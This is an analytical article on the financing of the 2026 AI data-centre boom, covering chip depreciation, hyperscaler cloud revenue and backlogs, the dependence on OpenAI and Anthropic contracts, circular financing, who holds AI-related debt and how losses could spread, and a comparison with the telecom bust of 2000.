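The yearly cost depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on the cost of capital. At an 8% cost of capital, chips that last three years instead of six add $86 billion a year. If the chips last five years, raising the cost of capital from 5% to 12% adds $37 billion a year.

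These amounts are what remains after running costs. If electricity, staff and repairs take a third of revenue, customers have to pay about $226 billion a year, or $329 billion if the chips last only three years.

All of that is for a single year's spending. If the companies spent $750 billion every year, five batches of equipment would eventually be in use at once, and the yearly revenue needed would exceed $1.1 trillion. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google currently bring in about $440 billion a year. Three years of growth at 40% would take them past $1.1 trillion, so the target isn't absurd, but the companies plan to spend a lot more than $750 billion in 2027. (Cloud customers don't have to supply all the revenue. Meta mostly expects to earn its money back from advertising, and some of Amazon's spending is on warehouses.)

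### How long chips last

A chip can keep working long after it stops being worth running. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, and at some point the owner would rather give the space and power to a newer one. A shortage of computing delays that point because customers who can't get new chips will rent old ones, and a glut would bring it forward. A fall in demand would therefore both lower rents and make owners' chips obsolete sooner.

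Companies choose how many years to depreciate their equipment over. Spreading $500 billion evenly over five years reduces profit by $100 billion a year, compared with $83 billion over six years and $167 billion over three. The choice affects reported profit but not cash. A company that assumes six years but replaces its chips after four will have overstated its profit in each of those four years, and must then write off the remaining third of the cost at once.

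Depreciation also lags spending, which makes current profits look better. In the September quarter, Alphabet spent about six times as much on property and equipment as it deducted in depreciation. With the split and lifetimes used above, a full year of spending at that rate would eventually add about $7.7 billion to each quarter's depreciation, or around 70% of Google Cloud's operating income for the September quarter. Cloud revenue should also be higher by then, and some of the equipment is for Google's own services, but current cloud profits include little of the cost of the construction now under way.

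### Cloud revenue and signed orders

Cloud revenue grew very quickly in the September quarter. The table combines Amazon's results with figures from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (2026), and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service.

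| Business | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Growth from a year earlier | Operating income | Signed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion | $578 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | no figure | $677 billion (all commercial products) |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | over $460 billion (end of March) |
| Oracle | no figure | no figure | no figure | about $664 billion |

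Google Cloud's operating margin rose to 36%, from about 24% a year earlier, when its operating income was $3.6 billion. AWS's margin rose from about 35% to 39%. Margins would probably have fallen if the companies had been winning customers mainly by charging too little, even allowing for the delay in depreciation.

Amazon's recent growth passes a rough version of the repayment test. In the example, each dollar of capital expenditure requires about 30 cents of revenue a year. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, which would require about $39 billion a year in revenue. AWS's quarterly revenue rose by $13 billion in the year to September 2026, or $52 billion annualized. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, which would require $66 billion. AWS growth of 40%, the rate Andy Jassy expects in each of the next two years, would add about $74 billion.

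This comparison doesn't match revenue to particular sites, and older data centers probably produced some of the growth. It also covers only the first year, while the equipment has to generate revenue for five years.

A cloud company's backlog, the amount customers have contracted to pay for services it hasn't yet delivered, gives some information about revenue in later years. Nikkei put the combined backlog of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon at about $1.45 trillion at the end of March 2026. By the end of September, Microsoft's had grown 73% in a year and Amazon's had at least doubled, to $578 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. With Google Cloud's March figure, from Capital Brief, the three companies' total is at least $1.7 trillion. Including Oracle's backlog, it is about $2.4 trillion, nearly five times what the five hyperscalers owed on bonds and loans in mid-2026.

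Comparing the backlog with debt overstates the companies' ability to repay, because a backlog is future revenue, not profit. The companies still have to build and run much of the capacity before they can collect the money. Microsoft's total also includes ordinary software subscriptions. AWS's backlog equals about three years of its current revenue, a short period compared with the term of a 40-year bond.

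### How much of the backlog rests on two customers

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers, account for a very large share of these orders. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI and $671.5 billion by Anthropic. Microsoft, the next-largest buyer, has contracts worth $70.9 billion.

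The table compares the two developers' contracts with each supplier's total backlog. The figure for Alphabet is the minimum Anthropic has promised to pay it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

| Supplier | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Share of the supplier's signed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | 45% |
| Microsoft | about $295 billion | 44% |
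| Amazon | $248 billion | 43% |
| Alphabet | at least $121 billion | 26% |

The shares are approximate because AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including some amounts that are only upper limits, and OpenAI has already used part of what it ordered from Microsoft. Alphabet's share is also based on figures from different dates, a November filing and a March backlog. Still, about 40% of the $2.4 trillion seems to depend on two young companies, neither of which makes an operating profit.

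Their results for the September quarter were very different. The main source is Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI's unadjusted loss is from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
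| Operating result | −$13.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.5 billion |

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Investors had tried to correct for this by raising OpenAI's figure. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a yearly rate of about $70 billion had been circulating among investors before OpenAI told them in early October that the rate was approaching $50 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell 6% on the day the Financial Times reported this.

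OpenAI's position then got worse. Its annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below what it had hoped for, and Landymore reports that it was having trouble raising $20 billion from investors. In the September quarter, it paid Microsoft alone $10 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That was about as much as OpenAI received from all its customers, so investors had to cover its other bills. If the whole payment was for Azure, OpenAI supplied about 30% of Azure's revenue.

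Anthropic looks much healthier, but its spending commitments far exceed what its customers have committed to buy. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's future cloud purchases at no less than $475 billion, much of which it owes whether or not it uses the computing. As of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic paid the $475 billion evenly over seven years, it would owe $68 billion a year, which is all of its revenue at the September quarter's rate.

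Anthropic can't easily escape these contracts. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable. The deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft let Anthropic leave if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, but not because demand is weak. These terms protect the suppliers only while Anthropic can pay. It is now much more likely to be able to, because it raised $81 billion in its November share sale. Its computing costs also fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

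### Circular financing

Some of the money AI developers spend on computing comes from the companies that sell it to them. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, a cloud company might buy $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which then spends the $10 billion on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to supply.

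| Step | Change in the cloud company's cash | What the cloud company reports |
|---|---|---|
| It buys shares in the developer | −$10 billion | An investment worth $10 billion |
| The developer spends the money on computing | +$10 billion | $10 billion of revenue |
| The cloud company pays to supply the computing | −$6 billion | $4 billion of profit |

The cloud company ends up with $6 billion less cash, $4 billion of reported profit and a stake in the developer. Because the stake cost only $6 billion, the deal is excellent if the developer succeeds. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses that money, and the profit it reported earlier was misleading evidence of demand.

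In several deals, a tech company both invests in an AI developer and sells it computing. According to Parameter, an October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI, then worth $135 billion, and committed OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, describes the holders of one class of its stock as "primarily strategic business partners". Zinner found some of the same companies among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders.

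These stakes also make a supplier's net income harder to interpret. Amazon's operating income rose in the third quarter of 2026, but its net income fell, mainly because the year-earlier figure had included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

Developers in circular financing deals do use the computing, so their demand is real, but Nikkei worries that these deals make demand from final customers hard to judge. One way to estimate that demand is by the share of a developer's spending that its own customers cover. OpenAI's revenue covered about 48% of its adjusted operating costs in the September quarter, so investors paid for the rest. Anthropic's covered about 97% of its full operating costs. The criticism was therefore fair for OpenAI but much weaker for Anthropic, although some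 of Anthropic's customers may themselves be startups spending investors' money.

### How lenders financed Anthropic's computing

Anthropic has also obtained computing power through deals in which suppliers provide guarantees instead of cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to a building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

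The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A special purpose vehicle borrows the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and leases the equipment to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on the senior debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

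| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, A1 | $6 billion | Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | yes |
| Senior, A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| Junior, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The junior lenders want 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats that gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because part of the extra interest compensates the junior lenders for being repaid after the senior lenders.

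The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data center sites. Fluidstack rents the sites and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's initial lease is for ten years. The debt there carries 7.75% interest, so lenders still see a fair amount of risk despite Google's support.

If the chip lease repays the whole $34.5 billion over five years, Anthropic will owe about $8 billion a year, not including rent and electricity. That was nearly all of its revenue when it announced the plan, and is about 12% now. The lenders gambled that revenue would grow, and so far it has.

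Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. The case supports that conclusion, as does Broadcom's $63 billion deal in October. The case is weaker evidence that lenders expect AI revenue to cover the cost, because only $4.5 billion of the chip debt, or 13%, went to Anthropic without a supplier's guarantee.

### What executives and analysts expect

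Jassy has "high confidence" that Amazon's AI investment "will be monetized", according to The Next Web. He bases this on how quickly customers take up new capacity, which Amazon adds at about one AI chip every 14 seconds, according to D'Innocenzio. He also expects Amazon's own chips, which reduce its dependence on Nvidia, to bring in more than $10 billion in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE.

Jassy thinks AWS can reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Two years of 40% growth would take it from $184 billion to about $361 billion. It would then need to grow about 14% a year to reach $1 trillion by the tenth year, which is plausible for a successful cloud company. To get there by the fifth year, it would need three more years of 40% growth, which is much harder at that size.

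Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also says demand for computing keeps exceeding supply. His statement is weaker evidence than Jassy's because Meta uses most of its computing itself. A company can always find uses for more chips, but its own demand doesn't show that anyone will pay enough for the results to cover the cost.

Jason Pompeii of Fitch thinks the return isn't yet known, and in July he described much of the demand as hype. Cloud revenue growth has sped up at Amazon and Google since then, which weakens his argument about demand. The return is still uncertain because most of the equipment is new and its cost would take years to recover.

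A customer's failure would probably do limited damage to the large cloud companies while computing is scarce, because they could rent the capacity to other customers. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, sees little near-term contract risk for them, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He is more worried about companies that mainly rent out computing, which rely on expensive financing and would suffer if the shortage eased. Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading AI models within two or three years, with most businesses using several. If he is right, AWS could lose one developer as a customer without losing demand for AI.

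### Prices and profits when the bonds fall due

The shortage that supports today's prices may not last, since the companies are spending heavily to end it. They could even create a glut, as telecom companies did when they laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers turned out to need after 2000. Even without a glut, a company that buys better chips in 2029 will get more computing per dollar and can charge less than the owner of chips from 2026.

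Some prices already appear to be falling. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers AI models from several developers, grew nearly sevenfold in a year, Wallstreetcn reports. The number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, grew nearly 17-fold. The two figures don't cover exactly the same customers, but they suggest the price per token fell by more than half. Lower prices helped increase usage, so they aren't necessarily bad for Amazon. OpenAI's revenue also jumped in the third quarter, partly because it cut prices aggressively, but that growth then stopped.

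The repayment example assumed that equipment brings in the same cash every year. In SemiAnalysis's illustration, the prices that Nvidia guarantees fall by the equivalent of about 18% a year. Those are minimum prices, not a forecast. But if the cash from the $500 billion of equipment fell that fast, it would have to start at $174 billion in the first year instead of $125 billion, and it would fall to $79 billion by the fifth. A company that brought in $125 billion in the first year could easily conclude, wrongly, that its investment was on track.

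Long contracts delay this problem by fixing the customer's payments. When the contracts end, customers will compare the old chips with whatever is new.

Most of the bonds last longer than the contracts or the chips. Amazon borrowed $25 billion in July, but only $8.5 billion of that is due by 2031, when equipment bought in 2026 will reach the end of the five-year life assumed in the example. Amazon will have to repay the other $16.5 billion with income from later equipment or from its other businesses.

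Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are safe borrowers today because of their other businesses, but AI could damage some of those businesses. Growth in Google Search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told clients that investors feared AI was "cannibalizing the franchise", according to Gerut. Search revenue is still growing, so this is more of a risk to repayments in the 2030s than to those due in the next few years.

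Oracle has less time, since about $10 billion of its debt comes due by May 2028 and its largest customer's revenue stopped growing in the fall.

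## Who holds the debt and how losses could spread

If AI revenue falls short, which lenders lose money will depend on what each was counting on for repayment. An insurer that owns Alphabet's bonds can rely on Alphabet's whole business, including advertising. A private credit fund, which lends directly to companies instead of buying bonds in the public market, may be relying on the rent from a single data center.

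### The lenders, by type of debt

Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, estimated the amounts of five kinds of AI debt in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* The amounts add up to about $1.07 trillion.

| Type of debt | Amount | Main lenders | What repays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520 billion | Bond funds (including index funds), insurers and pension funds | The company's whole business |
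| Project and data center loans | $250 billion | Banks, private credit funds and insurers | Rent from the site's tenants |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Private credit funds, using money from pension plans, endowments and insurers | Varies |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Insurers and pension funds | Rent or lease payments from a group of assets |
| Loans to specialist computing companies, backed by chips and other assets | $35 billion | Banks and private credit funds | Customers' contracts, or a sale of the chips |

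The figure for ordinary bonds is fairly reliable, since the companies' own accounts showed about $483 billion of bonds and loans in mid-2026. The other figures are rougher. Hepp describes the private credit figure as an estimate. That estimate is close to a BIS figure of more than $200 billion, reported by Universal Asset Owners (2026), but Hepp may have used the same research.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the debt raised through leases, joint ventures and similar structures at $1.4 trillion, over $850 billion more than Hepp's total for everything except the hyperscalers' bonds. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, but its size means that nobody has a dependable count of the private debt. Hepp's total also seems to leave out Broadcom's $63 billion deal in October.

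In 2025, Morgan Stanley projected that private credit would supply about $800 billion, or roughly 70%, of the debt for the hyperscalers' expansion through 2028, and that corporate bonds would supply only about $200 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft for Brookings. But four hyperscalers had already sold about $300 billion of bonds between January 2025 and early July 2026, so ordinary bond investors hold more of the debt than Morgan Stanley expected.

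Banks often lend while a data center is under construction. Once it opens, the developer usually replaces the construction loan with longer-term debt from insurers or other investors. If those investors lose interest before the building is finished, the bank may have to hold the loan for longer than the two or three years it planned. Banks also give credit lines to private credit funds, which lend the money to data center projects.

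Borrowers securitize some of the longer-term debt by pooling loans or leases and selling senior and junior claims on the payments. Insurers and pension funds buy much of this debt, according to Fortune (2025).

Two private credit lenders also told Fortune that some developers were asking to borrow more than the cost of construction, and that one had asked for 150% of it. A finished site with a good tenant can be worth more than it cost to build, so lending that much isn't always unreasonable. But an owner who has put in no money has much less to lose by walking away. The lenders described requests rather than completed loans, and two accounts from December 2025 can't show how common such loans became.

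### What the Federal Reserve found

According to Lichtenberg, the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026 put AI-related borrowing at about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed calls this category "advanced computing".

The 31% is AI companies' share of new non-financial debt, so a fund manager with new money to invest finds them behind almost one in three dollars of it. Their share of all corporate bonds is smaller, because most bonds now in investors' hands come from earlier years and other industries.

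The Fed also estimated that in October, borrowers owed more than $1.1 trillion in debt tied to advanced computing and sold in public markets. This is about twice Hepp's figure for hyperscaler bonds, probably because it also covers chipmakers and other borrowers. The Fed's estimate does not include private loans.

The largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure, according to EconoTimes. The Fed included their exposure to:

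- large technology companies
- data center developers
- special purpose vehicles that finance computing
- private credit vehicles
- utilities involved in financing the buildout

These borrowers carry very different risks. A credit line to Microsoft is about as safe as corporate lending gets, and a utility can usually collect from its other customers if a data center closes. A loan to a developer with one financially weak tenant is much riskier. The $1 trillion is the amount banks have at stake, not what the Fed expects them to lose. Without a breakdown, the total doesn't show whether most of the lending is to companies like Microsoft or to companies like CoreWeave.

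The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, and its yearly stress test covers these exposures. Banks' capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses, was near a historical high, according to Yicai. But banks had large unrealized losses on fixed-rate loans and bonds. Those losses would grow if long-term rates rose further, so an AI downturn would be harder on banks if it came while Treasury yields were still climbing.

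According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles hold most of the riskier debt. Business development companies lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses and raise much of their money from individual investors.

### What the 87% in the Fed's survey measures

In a survey included in the same report, 20 of 23 respondents (87%) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring. New York Fed staff asked people at banks, broker-dealers, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks they considered most important over the next 12 to 18 months.

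The 87% figure measures how often respondents mentioned AI, not how likely they thought a crisis was. Their concerns also included high share prices and cyberattacks that use AI, according to Yicai, so the figure could include people who weren't worried about the debt.

The survey also collected views on how much damage each risk could do. There, cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt ranked highest.

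The two groups of respondents may not have contained the same people, but a rise from half to nearly all of them is too large to dismiss as chance. In the spring, geopolitical risks and an oil shock came first in the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, which also listed concerns about debt-financed AI spending. The Fed doesn't present the answers as its own views.

### How a loss would travel

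Suppose a special purpose vehicle spends $10 billion on a data center and its chips and rents both to an AI developer. The vehicle's owners put in $2 billion. A private credit fund lends $1.5 billion of junior debt, and banks and insurers lend $6.5 billion of senior debt. A chipmaker promises to cover the senior lenders' losses, up to $3 billion.

Then demand for paid computing weakens. Hepp thinks one cause could be the free model that a Chinese laboratory released in July 2026, which performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. The developer loses customers, can't raise more money from investors and stops paying rent. The data center goes idle, and the vehicle soon runs out of cash for its loan payments. If no new tenant appears, the lenders take the site and sell it.

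The next table shows who loses what at three sale prices. (It ignores unpaid interest and anything the vehicle has already repaid.)

| | Sells for $8 billion | Sells for $4 billion | Sells for $2 billion, and the chipmaker can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners lose | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Junior lender loses | nothing | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Chipmaker pays | nothing | $2.5 billion | nothing |
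| Senior lenders lose | nothing | nothing | $4.5 billion |

The senior lenders are safe in the first two cases and lose 69% of their money in the third. The two problems in the third case could have the same cause. If several AI developers failed at once, lenders would try to sell many used chips at the same time, and prices would fall. Meanwhile, the chipmaker would be selling fewer new chips and facing claims on its other guarantees.

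The loss can also reach companies that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose the private credit fund had $10 billion of loans before the failure and had borrowed $4 billion of that from a bank, so its debt was 40% of its assets. After losing $1.5 billion, it still owes $4 billion but has only $8.5 billion of assets, so the ratio is 47%. If its agreement with the bank sets a limit of 45%, it has to sell about $320 million of other loans to repay the bank.

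The bank hasn't lost anything, and it wouldn't unless the fund's remaining assets lost more than half their value. But the fund has sold loans owed by, say, dentists and trucking companies, and it will probably lend less to such businesses for a while. If many funds did this at the same time, businesses and other borrowers across the economy would pay more to borrow.

### Where strong companies would stop the losses

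A hyperscaler with plenty of income from other businesses could stop this chain at the start. If Microsoft were the tenant of the idle data center, it would keep paying rent, and the lenders would get their money on time. Microsoft's shareholders would take the loss through lower profits. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would also very likely make every payment on their ordinary bonds, though the prices of those bonds could fall sharply.

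Oracle would pass on more of the loss because it depends heavily on OpenAI and has much less other income. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle's bondholders and its landlords' lenders would be at risk. The senior lenders in the example might prefer Oracle to an AI developer as a tenant, but they could not rely on its promise to pay rent as much as on Microsoft's.

Hepp makes a similar argument about Broadcom's guarantee of debt for Anthropic's chips. Broadcom earns a large part of its income from AI chips, so its guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. Hepp compares Broadcom with the companies that insured mortgage-related bonds before the 2008 financial crisis and couldn't pay when many of those bonds failed together.

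The comparison with bond insurers is right about the timing but probably too harsh on Broadcom. The insurers did little except sell guarantees, and they had promised many times more than they owned. Broadcom also sells software and networking gear, and it could survive the failure of a single customer. The comparison will become closer if Broadcom and Nvidia give more guarantees. Alphabet's guarantees are stronger because they are backed mostly by advertising income, at least while that business stays healthy.

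A financially strong tenant protects lenders only while it has to pay. Chicago Booth notes that a ten-year contract offers little protection if the customer can cancel it after 90 days. Meta's short leases in Louisiana needed a separate guarantee for the same reason.

Hyperscalers can have little debt even when the sites they use have a lot. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, the hyperscalers pay for much of the computing equipment themselves, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply. Debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of those buildings. If it covers 75%, a 25% fall in a building's value wipes out the owners' investment, and any further fall puts the lenders' money at risk.

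### How large the credit losses could be

In Hepp's stress test, investors sharply lowered their valuations of AI companies, and lenders permanently lost between $60 billion and $140 billion, or roughly 6% to 13% of the AI debt Hepp counted. Private credit funds and specialized AI lending funds would lose first. Losses would then reach the pension plans and endowments that invest in those funds, insurers owned by private equity firms, and individual investors in business development companies. Banks and traditional insurers would lose less because they mostly hold senior debt.

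These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they depend on the rough estimates of private lending. They will also go out of date quickly. If AI debt doubled and lenders lost the same share of it, their losses would be $120 billion to $280 billion. That share could also rise if more of the new loans went to weaker borrowers.

Even $280 billion in losses would be unlikely to cause a banking crisis if pension plans and endowments bore most of them, because these institutions don't have depositors who can demand their money back overnight. Many private lenders also have little short-term debt of their own, so they can renegotiate a bad loan instead of selling it at once. Hepp expects losses to appear gradually, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower reported values.

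A slow loss is easier for the financial system to survive but harder to see. A private credit fund may update the value of its loans only every few months and has some discretion over the figure. Pension plans could keep putting money into such funds after the loans had gone bad.

Some investors can't wait, however. By the time of the Fed's report, business development companies' share prices had recently fallen, investors were taking out more than they put in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals, according to Yicai. Those limits protect a fund from having to sell its loans at low prices, but they can also frighten investors in similar funds into asking for their money back. The largest life insurers had unusually high debt relative to their capital, and hedge funds' borrowing was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013. An investor with a lot of debt may have to sell after a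 modest loss.

Diversification may protect investors less than usual. A pension plan might own Amazon shares, a data center fund, a private credit fund and bonds from an insurer that lends to data centers. Its reports would list these under four headings, but all depend partly on demand for AI computing.

### What central banks and researchers conclude

Officials differ more in emphasis than on the facts. BIS economists wrote in March that off-balance-sheet deals "strengthen links between hyperscalers and non‑bank investors", according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Bank of England is concerned that such deals make it harder to judge whether companies could afford their future liabilities, according to Morningstar. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns in its foreword that share prices depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts and that circular financing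 makes real demand hard to judge.

The Fed is less worried about banks but has a similar concern about where the losses would end up. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff had started modeling several scenarios for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment, according to Lichtenberg.

In September, Van Nieuwerburgh argued in a paper for Brookings that the new financing arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk". They let more investors share the cost, which should reduce any one lender's loss, but they also make those investors depend on the same few tenants. According to the March draft, such arrangements can cause serious financial trouble when expectations about demand or financing change. This does not mean a crisis is inevitable.

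*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) explains why an AI bust would probably differ from a broad credit bust like the one in 2008, when many families lost their homes because they couldn't pay their debts. In an AI bust, the defaults would mostly be at companies and special purpose vehicles. The Fed's report supports this view, since household debt has been falling relative to the economy and most homeowners have substantial equity in their homes.

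The evidence so far suggests that AI debt alone would not cause a repeat of the 2008 crisis, because the total is too small and banks hold too little of the risky part. This conclusion is less certain for private credit than for banks because the data on private credit are so poor. It could also change within a year or two if borrowing continues at its current pace.

### Losses that don't need a default

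Falling share prices and lower spending may be a larger danger to the economy than credit losses. In Hepp's stress test, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, at least 70 times the credit losses. Most of that loss wouldn't cause any company to miss a bond payment, but it would shrink the retirement accounts of people who own index funds, and some of them would spend less. AI companies would also find it harder to raise money by selling shares, which would leave weaker ones more dependent on lenders.

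Lower share prices and more cautious lenders could then lead companies to stop building. Chipmakers, construction firms and makers of power equipment would lose orders even if borrowers kept up payments on every existing loan. Utilities might be left with power lines and plants built for data centers that never opened, and would probably try to recover some of the cost from other customers.

Van Nieuwerburgh found in a March draft that AI investment accounted for essentially all US economic growth in the last quarter of 2025. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. This probably overstates the effect, because some of the workers and money would have gone to other projects.

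The September version puts the buildout at an average of 3.6% of US economic output a year through 2032. If companies halved that spending, the direct reduction would equal 1.8% of output. Suppliers abroad, especially in Taiwan, would bear much of the reduction because the United States imports many of the chips and servers.

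## The comparison with the dot-com and telecom boom

The last big bust in American technology investment began in 2000, and people who worry about AI debt often call it the dot-com crash. Internet companies' share prices collapsed first, and then telephone and network companies that had borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable went bankrupt. The bankruptcies are a better precedent for bondholders than the fall in share prices, because lenders had supplied much of the money for the cable networks.

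### Two crashes

Most dot-coms, such as the online pet shop Pets.com, raised money by selling shares. When the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, shareholders lost heavily, but most dot-coms had almost no debt to default on.

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the telecom boom to 1997, after new technology and new rules had changed the industry. A 1996 law had opened American local telephone markets to competition. New carriers borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable, often before they had customers. Telecom companies' share of new US junk bonds rose from about 15% in 1997 to nearly half in 2000.

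US telecom capital spending reached $120 billion in 2000, about 1.2% of the country's economic output (Asia Times, 2025). By mid-2001, telecom companies owed $650 billion, according to Internet News' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. Noam (2006) puts the industry's worldwide debt at over $1 trillion, so the $650 billion figure probably covers fewer countries or companies.

Prices have nearly doubled since then, so $1 trillion at the time is about $1.9 trillion today. That is close to the rough total for AI debt that Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates imply. Telecom debt was larger relative to the economy, because US output has since roughly tripled in dollar terms. But the similar totals are a good reason not to dismiss the comparison on size alone.

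Global Crossing, which had built an undersea and overland fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, a long-distance and internet carrier, followed in July with what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. WorldCom had also fraudulently inflated its profits by recording billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investment.

American companies defaulted on a record $96.9 billion of junk bonds in 2002. Telecom and other communications companies accounted for over $50 billion of that, which would be more than $90 billion in today's prices. Lenders lost less than this because they recover something after most defaults. Still, Hepp's stress test, in which AI lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion, doesn't look extreme compared with a single bad year for telecom.

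The damage spread beyond lenders. According to Noam, telecom shares lost $4 trillion in value and network companies halved their capital investment. The industry stabilized only in 2004.

### Why growing demand didn't save the carriers

Use of telecom services kept growing throughout the crash. Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied internet traffic, points out in a presentation that total revenue from these services was still increasing. Wireless was booming, and the established local telephone companies were stable.

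The carriers had planned for much faster growth than occurred. Odlyzko lists "Internet traffic doubles every three months" among the boom's most destructive myths. At that rate, traffic would grow about 65,000-fold in four years. Actual growth was much closer to doubling once a year, or 16-fold in four years. A company that built for the faster rate would have had thousands of times more capacity than it needed after four years.

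Long-distance fiber mileage grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, according to Odlyzko. Better equipment also let each strand carry far more data, so capacity grew much faster than mileage. Several carriers sold this capacity on the same routes, and prices collapsed.

An invented example shows how a carrier could fail while its sales volume soared. Suppose it owes $1 billion of interest a year and expects $1.5 billion of revenue. It then sells three times as much capacity as planned, but at a fifth of the planned price:

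$1.5 billion × 3 × 0.2 = $0.9 billion

The carrier can't even pay its interest, let alone its staff.

Some of the boom's optimism was right but premature. The Dallas Fed (2002) describes hopes for television over the internet and music downloads. Both later became enormous businesses, but too late to help an investor whose bond was due in 2005.

Defenders of AI spending often point to rapid growth at Amazon Web Services. That growth is good evidence that customers want computing, but it doesn't rule out a glut, because customers also wanted bandwidth during the telecom glut of 2001. Falling rents for AI chips would be an earlier warning of a glut than falling usage.

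### The argument in 2026

In July 2026, the public argument over data center debt was mostly about whether the borrowers could afford it. Gil Luria of DA Davidson thought the debt would look bad only if it were about ten times larger. Jason Pompeii of Fitch doubted the demand for AI. The telecom carriers had too little income for their debts and too few customers for their cables. Luria's point is a strong objection to comparing four of the five companies with those carriers, but Pompeii's concern is closer to what went wrong with fiber.

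On June 2, the historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026) wrote of the AI buildout, "I am genuinely frightened." Ahamed had just finished a book on the American railroad boom of the 1870s and described that boom as the last time private money had poured into new infrastructure on a comparable scale, about 2% to 3% of economic output. The bond manager PIMCO takes a milder position, calling past booms a cautionary guide but not a perfect template.

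The Federal Reserve said in its November 13 financial stability report that the pace of AI investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecom cycle, according to Yicai. It added that, at least until this year, the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow for investment on that scale.

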